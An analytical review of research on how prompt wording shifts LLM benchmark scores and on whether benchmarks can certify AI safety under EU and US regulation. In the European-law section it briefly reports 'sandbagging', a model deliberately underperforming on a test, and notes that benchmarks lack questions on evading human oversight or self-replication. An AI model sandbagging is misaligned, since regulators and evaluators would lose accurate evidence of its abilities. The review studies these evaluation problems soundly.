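Running thousands of prompts is too expensive for most evaluators. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a way to work out how many they need. They imagine the set S of all meaning-preserving versions of a benchmark's prompts and want two facts about a model: its mean score over S, and the variance of its scores around that mean. A random sample S′ of n prompts counts as reliable if, for both of these quantities μ,

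P(|μ(S′) − μ(S)| > ε) < δ

In words, the chance that the sample's value misses the full value by more than ε must be below δ. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose ε and δ. Lior and colleagues set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the estimate should be within 1 percentage point at least 90% of the time.
2. Decide which features of the prompt to vary, which defines S.
3. Run a cheap reference model on a large number of prompts (they use 100) and treat the result as the full value. Then take smaller samples from those 100 and find the smallest n at which the samples are reliably close to it.
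4. Run every model on n random prompts and report the distribution of its scores.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points. The mean score over n prompts then has a standard deviation of 4/√n. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so estimating the mean to within 1 point with 90% probability requires 1.645 × 4/√n ≤ 1, which means at least 44 prompts.

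The third step departs from the definition in two ways. It requires 95% of the samples to be close enough rather than 90%, which alone would raise the answer to 62 prompts. It also draws the samples from the same 100 prompts that supply the "full" value, so they fall too close to it and the procedure would stop at about 39. The two departures nearly cancel in this example, since 39 prompts bring the mean within 1 point about 88% of the time. The condition on the variance has almost no effect at ε = 0.01, because every variance that Lior and colleagues report is below 0.01.

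They applied the recipe to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). The table gives standard deviations across prompts, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions per prompt | Mean scores (%) | Spread, four steadier models | Spread, most variable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
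| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 29 to 47 | 1.7 to 3.2 | 7.1 |
| SimpleQA | 1,000 | 27 to 47 | 1.0 to 1.7 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 5,700 | 75 to 86 | below 0.7 to 1.4 | 5.6 |

On MMLU, three models had mean scores of 85% or 86%, so a single prompt could put any of them first. The number of prompts needed for a reliable score differed between models and between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B needed more than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so an evaluator can use the smaller model, which is cheaper to run, to get a safe estimate of how many prompts the larger one needs.

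One limit of the method is its cost. Lior and colleagues spent $420 on the reference model alone, and evaluations that use a second language model as a judge cost more. An evaluator with less money can use fewer prompts and accept a larger error. More seriously, the method treats all variations as equally likely. Users separate answer options with new lines more often than with tabs, so the mean over S is not the accuracy a typical user would see. The mean also depends on which variations the evaluator thought to include.

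### Are the models sensitive, or the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) challenged this line of research. They suspected that models often give the right answer in an unexpected form and that crude scoring marks it wrong. Rewording the prompt would then lower the score by changing the form of the answer, even though the answer was still right.

They tested four open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompts for each, and scored them in two ways. The traditional method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, without letting it write an answer. It scores open questions by using a program to extract the answer and compare it with the key. In the other method, the model answered freely and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct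 one.

The difference was striking on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under traditional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ran from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean was 90% and its standard deviation 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

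They also calculated how well the rankings from different prompts agreed, using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. These are the figures for the four open models:

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The mathematics benchmark MATH is a useful control because its traditional scoring program recognises equivalent expressions. Both methods gave a correlation of 0.96 there. The improvement on other benchmarks therefore seems to come from better recognition of correct answers, not from judges being lenient or blurring the differences between models.

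The GPQA-Diamond result is less reassuring. Hua and colleagues report a judged correlation of 0.90 when they include the commercial models, but those models are stronger, which makes part of the ranking easy. Among the four similar open models, the correlation is only 0.50. In their human check, people marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions overall but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, where the model got nearly half the questions right with some prompts and wrong with others. These changes can cancel out in the average score but still matter to someone who asks a question once.

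This objection weakens some of the Jerusalem group's studies more than others. It applies most strongly to *State of What Art?*, because Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected answer on the BIG-bench tasks and used LMENTRY's own scoring script for the rest. When a colon raises a model's score from 4% to 65%, it may have changed only the layout of the answer. A wrong layout can still break software that expects a fixed format, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to understand the task.

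The *DOVE* data are harder to dismiss, because Habba and colleagues matched each output to the answer option closest in meaning and still found large spreads in scores. But they tested small models, and some of the spread came from the order of the answer options.

*ReliableEval* is the closest test because Lior and colleagues used a language-model judge for SimpleQA, but they also drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000 for each prompt. For a model with 40% accuracy, changing the questions alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, roughly the spread of the four steadier models. Only the fifth model's spread, 7 points, is clearly too large to be explained this way. On GPQA-Diamond the questions stayed the same, but a model that answered the 198 questions independently for each prompt would still vary by about 3.5 points, and again only one model exceeded that. GPT-4o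 also ran with a setting that makes its answers partly random, so some of its spread would have appeared even with a fixed prompt.

Hua and colleagues are probably right that poor scoring caused much of the most extreme sensitivity to prompt wording. For most of the larger models, the remaining sensitivity is a few points, which is still enough to reorder models with close scores. Measuring it properly would require repeating *ReliableEval* with fixed questions and a judge for every benchmark.

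### Newer models

In *Brittlebench* (2026, revised October 2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models. They made four kinds of change to the prompts: word-level damage, such as typos and missing small words; padding with extra symbols or blank lines; added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrasing. For each kind, the table shows how many points a model lost under the worst variation, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

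| Model | Word-level damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the change closest to the one Mizrahi and colleagues studied, now lowers most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 is the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. Typos and missing words still lower every model's score. The table reports the worst variation of each kind, so a typical one lowers scores less.

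A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between neighbours. Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in right and wrong answers between question difficulty and the prompt. The prompt accounted for about half of the variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each prompt was run only once, so its effect could not be separated from chance. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

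In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found smaller effects when testing eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The prompts were a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an order to reply with one letter. GPT-5, this time with its reasoning on, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and no other leading model's score changed by more than a point. Scores this close to 100% have little room to vary, but the scores of two small models, at around 60%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points. Ku did not test typos or padding, so the results are compatible with those of Romanou and colleagues. If models from 2025 are a guide, current models seem to be affected little by the style of a clean prompt and more by typos or padding.

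*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models grow and when prompts include worked examples. Chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions, are also less sensitive than the base models they come from.

That further training may also strengthen some biases. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues tested language models for three biases seen in human decisions and reasoning, including the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. The biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A model can therefore answer more consistently across prompts and still be influenced by irrelevant features of a choice.

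## What benchmark results can prove about safety and understanding

A difference of a few points between prompts matters more when a regulator has set a pass mark than when researchers are ranking models. Ex ante regulation requires a company to show that a product is safe before putting it to use. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Renana Keydar and colleagues argue that no benchmark score, the obvious evidence for AI, is enough to show this. Keydar and her co-author Gadi Perl work in the Hebrew University's law faculty. The group released the paper in January 2025 and added an experiment in December.

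### The argument

1. Ex ante regulation uses a product's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use.
2. That prediction needs a causal theory connecting the two.
3. Deep learning, the method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such theory.
4. Passing a benchmark therefore cannot certify that an AI system is safe.

They use car safety as their model of success. An American standard tests cars mainly at 35 mph (56 km/h). Newton's second law, F = m × a, makes the result useful for other speeds. A car decelerates less in a slower crash, so the force is smaller, and a car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h. They say drug trials work similarly. If doctors set the dose by body weight, the results for patients of one weight indicate how future patients of about that weight will respond.

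A deep learning model calculates its output from billions of numbers, not from predefined features like mass or body weight. Training adjusts these numbers to exploit any useful correlations, including spurious ones. Stanovsky and colleagues cite one model that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", and another that labelled all sports pictures as tennis. Publishing a model's design and training data wouldn't solve this, because nobody can yet work out from them why the model gives a particular answer.

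Their main example is a talking toy for children. A regulator wants it to refuse dangerous requests and writes a small benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. By accident, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no harmless one does. A toy that refuses whenever it detects "help" gets a perfect score, but it still answers dangerous requests that don't contain the word.

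The regulator could fix this flaw by adding harmless requests with "help" and dangerous ones without it. But other accidental patterns may remain, and as Schwartz and Stanovsky argued about balancing datasets, nobody can remove them all. The example shows that a dangerous toy can get a perfect score. The chance of this depends on how the regulator chose the requests, and six hand-written ones are close to the worst case.

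### Testing refusals with different prompts

The December experiment used AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) write in *Bench-2-CoP* that it checks models against risks relevant to regulation in different jurisdictions. Stanovsky and colleagues gave 160 of its requests, each in 20 prompt variations, to 11 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, for a total of 35,200 responses. Another language model graded the responses.

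Refusal scores varied by at least 5% for most models, and by up to 20% for one. A company could therefore pass or fail depending on which prompt the regulator used. If these figures are the gap in percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, 5% is 8 of the 160 requests and 20% is 32.

Chance could explain the smaller differences. A model with an independent 90% chance of refusing each request would show a range of about 9 points in its refusal rate across 20 prompts, even if all the prompts were equally good. A range of 20 points is too large for chance to explain. The cause hardly matters to a single user, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in one wording and grants it in another isn't safe.

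The experiment included no leading commercial model and had few scenarios in each risk category. It also measured refusals rather than harm to users. Its result supports the conclusion that one prompt is not enough to certify a model, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion. A regulator could test many prompts and report the whole distribution of results, as Lior and colleagues recommend in *ReliableEval*. The experiment doesn't test whether certification needs a causal theory.

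### Is a causal theory necessary?

Medicine is a doubtful example for the second premise. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers don't fully know how it works. The main evidence for many drugs is a randomised trial, which assigns patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or another treatment. With enough patients, a large difference between the groups must come from the drug, whatever its mechanism.

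Stanovsky and colleagues' own example of failed regulation supports the same point. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. The US Food and Drug Administration then demanded stricter trials and proof of safety and efficacy, without waiting for a theory of how the drug caused them.

They concede that approved drugs have unexplained side effects, and they ask only for the best available scientific theory. Biology also gives some reason to expect future patients to react like those in the trial. There is less reason to expect a chatbot to behave as it did in testing, because people use it in new ways every month.

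Still, random sampling can limit a product's average failure rate without any theory of its workings. Suppose that the toy gives a dangerous answer in a share p of all conversations. The chance of finding none in n randomly chosen conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of finding none in n random conversations falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if checkers find no dangerous answer in 3,000 random conversations, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A toy that only reacted to the word "help" would probably fail this test if children often made dangerous requests without using that word.

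Even with this guarantee, the toy could give many dangerous answers. If 100,000 children each have ten conversations a day with it, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million conversations without a failure. The sample must also resemble later use, and the toy has no real use to sample before release, so the company would need a supervised trial with children. A low average rate also doesn't protect against someone who searches for prompts that produce dangerous answers.

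Such cases call for a proof that covers every input. Stanovsky and colleagues report that even a trivial property, such as whether a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter, is too hard to verify at scale. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient general method for it would solve a famous open question in computer science. Using a smaller, simpler model doesn't help enough, because small models perform worse and are still too complex to interpret.

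An ordinary program could correct the capitals after the model has finished. Some guarantees are therefore possible for a product but not for the model inside it. However, no simple program can recognise every dangerous answer.

So the conclusion holds for guarantees about every case and for rare disasters, but not for average failure rates. Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they say nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

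### Their replies to objections

They consider the proposal to build benchmarks from typical user interactions, and reply that developers would overfit them. If companies keep changing their models until one passes, that model may have passed by luck or by exploiting quirks of the test. They add that this happens even with hidden benchmarks.

This is a strong objection to reusing one fixed test, but a much weaker one if the regulator draws new conversations each time. Even testing many models on one sample is manageable if the developer finalizes them all in advance. Keeping the same overall confidence for 1,000 versions requires a sample only about 3.3 times as large. This calculation no longer holds once developers adjust their models in response to the results.

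Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose a remedy of this kind, with secret and regularly renewed questions but public procedures. They treat a score s as the sum of a model's true quality q, a systematic bias ξ and random noise ε, which shrinks as the benchmark's validity B rises:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

A larger or better test reduces the noise, but a shortcut like "help" is part of ξ and can remain. Replacing tests also gets harder as models improve, because only very hard questions still distinguish between them, and few experts can write those questions.

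Another objection is that humans are unpredictable too, and the law manages to regulate them. Stanovsky and colleagues answer that the law deters people by holding them personally accountable, whereas punishment cannot reform an AI system, though punishment can reform the company that sells the system. A better answer would be that examiners know from long experience how human drivers who pass a test behave on the road. A new model may do well on the same test questions and then make mistakes that no human would.

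The strongest objection is that cars and drugs are uncertain too. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that when a drug causes harm, scientists correct the theory and regulators adjust the rules, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct and so offers no certainty "to any extent". However, random sampling does provide some certainty, and developers can retrain or withdraw a model after an accident. They usually can't show that the fix also covers similar cases.

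Benchmark results are also useful evidence when users report that chatbots generally work for them. One person's experience reflects that person's habits and is weak evidence of how often the product fails for everyone else.

### Human oversight or a warning label

Since they don't trust tests of the model, Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate how it is used. The law would forbid autonomous AI in uses where a malfunction would be too grave, such as medical devices and border control. A human would have to review every suggestion and take responsibility for the decision, no matter how well the model had scored. For uses with an acceptable risk, such as games and spam filters, companies would have to attach warning labels like those on cigarettes, and users would decide whether to accept the risk. Stanovsky and colleagues leave it to regulators to decide which uses fall into each category.

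One advantage is that the rules wouldn't need rewriting for every new model. The weak point is the human overseer, who may start to approve every suggestion after checking hundreds that are mostly correct. The system would then be autonomous in practice, though a person could still be blamed for its mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise this danger of a "rubber stamp", and the opposite danger that an overseer ignores the model completely. They call for research on interfaces that keep people engaged.

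A regulator would still have to find out whether the oversight worked. The natural way is to insert known errors into the overseer's caseload and count how many the overseer misses. That is also a test on a sample, without a causal theory of the overseer, so the proposal needs the kind of evidence that the paper rejects for models.

Labels also have problems. Stanovsky and colleagues cite evidence that graphic cigarette warnings inform smokers, but also a study that casts doubt on their effect. One of their mock-up labels is for a toy, and the child who takes the risk can hardly be expected to weigh it.

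### Benchmarks in European law

The two tiers resemble the EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, requires testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk ones, and mostly requires transparency for the rest. They differ mainly in how much they rely on tests. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), benchmarks under the Act should help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning severe threats across the Union.

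Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that this benchmarking determines whether a high-risk system may enter the market. Stanovsky and colleagues complain that the Act encourages the development of benchmarks without specifying any. Together, these descriptions are worrying because market access would depend on tests that the law leaves to others to design.

Stanovsky and colleagues infer from such vague wording that regulators seem unaware of the problem. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but write in their own name, are a counterexample. They reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and list flaws including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and safety scores that mostly reflect general ability. They want better benchmarks and treat the current ones with caution.

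Others doubt that the tests measure the right thing. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Prandi and colleagues compared 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks with the risks named in the Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's duties for the most capable models. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

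The six benchmarks are a small selection and mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, so specialised safety tests may cover more. New questions can also fill this gap, but Stanovsky and colleagues' objection would apply to those questions too. The Code requires developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to report serious incidents, so it doesn't rely on a single test.

### Benchmarks in American bills

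The US Congress has three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4, 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Standard for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set safety standards |
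| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Official approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Outside testing has wide support. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline in November, the Republican Celeste Maloy said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

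Stanovsky and colleagues' argument supports the power in these bills to block a model that fails a test, because one harmful answer is enough to show that a model is dangerous. But passing a test can't show that a model is safe, just as a good Winogender score can't show that a system is unbiased. An approval under the MONITOR Act would therefore not prove safety, though it would be easy to mistake for proof.

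The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. Both measures allow for harms that the tests missed. Most of the Act's other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

The two-tier proposal covers less than these bills do. Stanovsky and colleagues address only malfunctions in unfamiliar situations. They set aside bias, models whose goals conflict with human intentions, and misuse, which a warning label on a chatbot would not prevent.

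### Zombies and understanding

Benchmarks also feature in arguments about whether language models understand text. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) ask what would follow if a model passed every one of them. They imagine Z, a chatbot that runs on ordinary hardware, performs only mathematical operations, and has code and training data that anyone can inspect. Z excels on every existing language benchmark and any future one, apparently without experiencing anything. It is a version of the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but feels nothing.

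Does Z understand? Goldstein and Stanovsky think that people who disagree about this are using the word in two ways, and they offer a definition for each:

- Functional understanding: a model understands a task if it performs it at least as well as a human expert.
- Conscious understanding: a model understands a task if it meets that condition and is also conscious, so that there is something it is like to be the model.

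Chess programs understand chess under the functional definition. Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that researchers have long used this definition in practice, treating success at a task as understanding and then choosing a harder task once machines mastered it. Researchers moved from chess to Go, for example. They similarly made less use of SNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, once models did very well on it.

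The conscious definition also has a long history. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. John Searle later imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. Goldstein and Stanovsky don't choose between the definitions, but for this one they recommend research on how consciousness arises in brains, because better benchmarks can't settle whether a model is conscious.

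Some philosophers would say Z is impossible, because nothing could perform so well without being conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky count this as a version of the conscious view, since it makes consciousness necessary for the performance.

Another objection is that understanding depends on how Z produces its answers. If Z only exploited spurious correlations or looked up answers in a huge table, many people would deny that it understood anything. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that such a Z couldn't exist. A correlation is spurious only if it fails in some cases, and a Z that relied on it would get those cases wrong. A finite table couldn't hold every answer, because a language allows infinitely many meaningful texts.

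The reply about the table is weaker, since people only read texts of limited length, so a large enough table could in principle cover them all, though no real computer could store it. The reply about correlations is sound, but only because Z passes every possible test. Real models, like the toy that refused whenever it detected "help", have passed only the tests people have given them. A perfect benchmark score therefore doesn't prove even functional understanding, which requires expert performance on the whole task, not just on the test questions.
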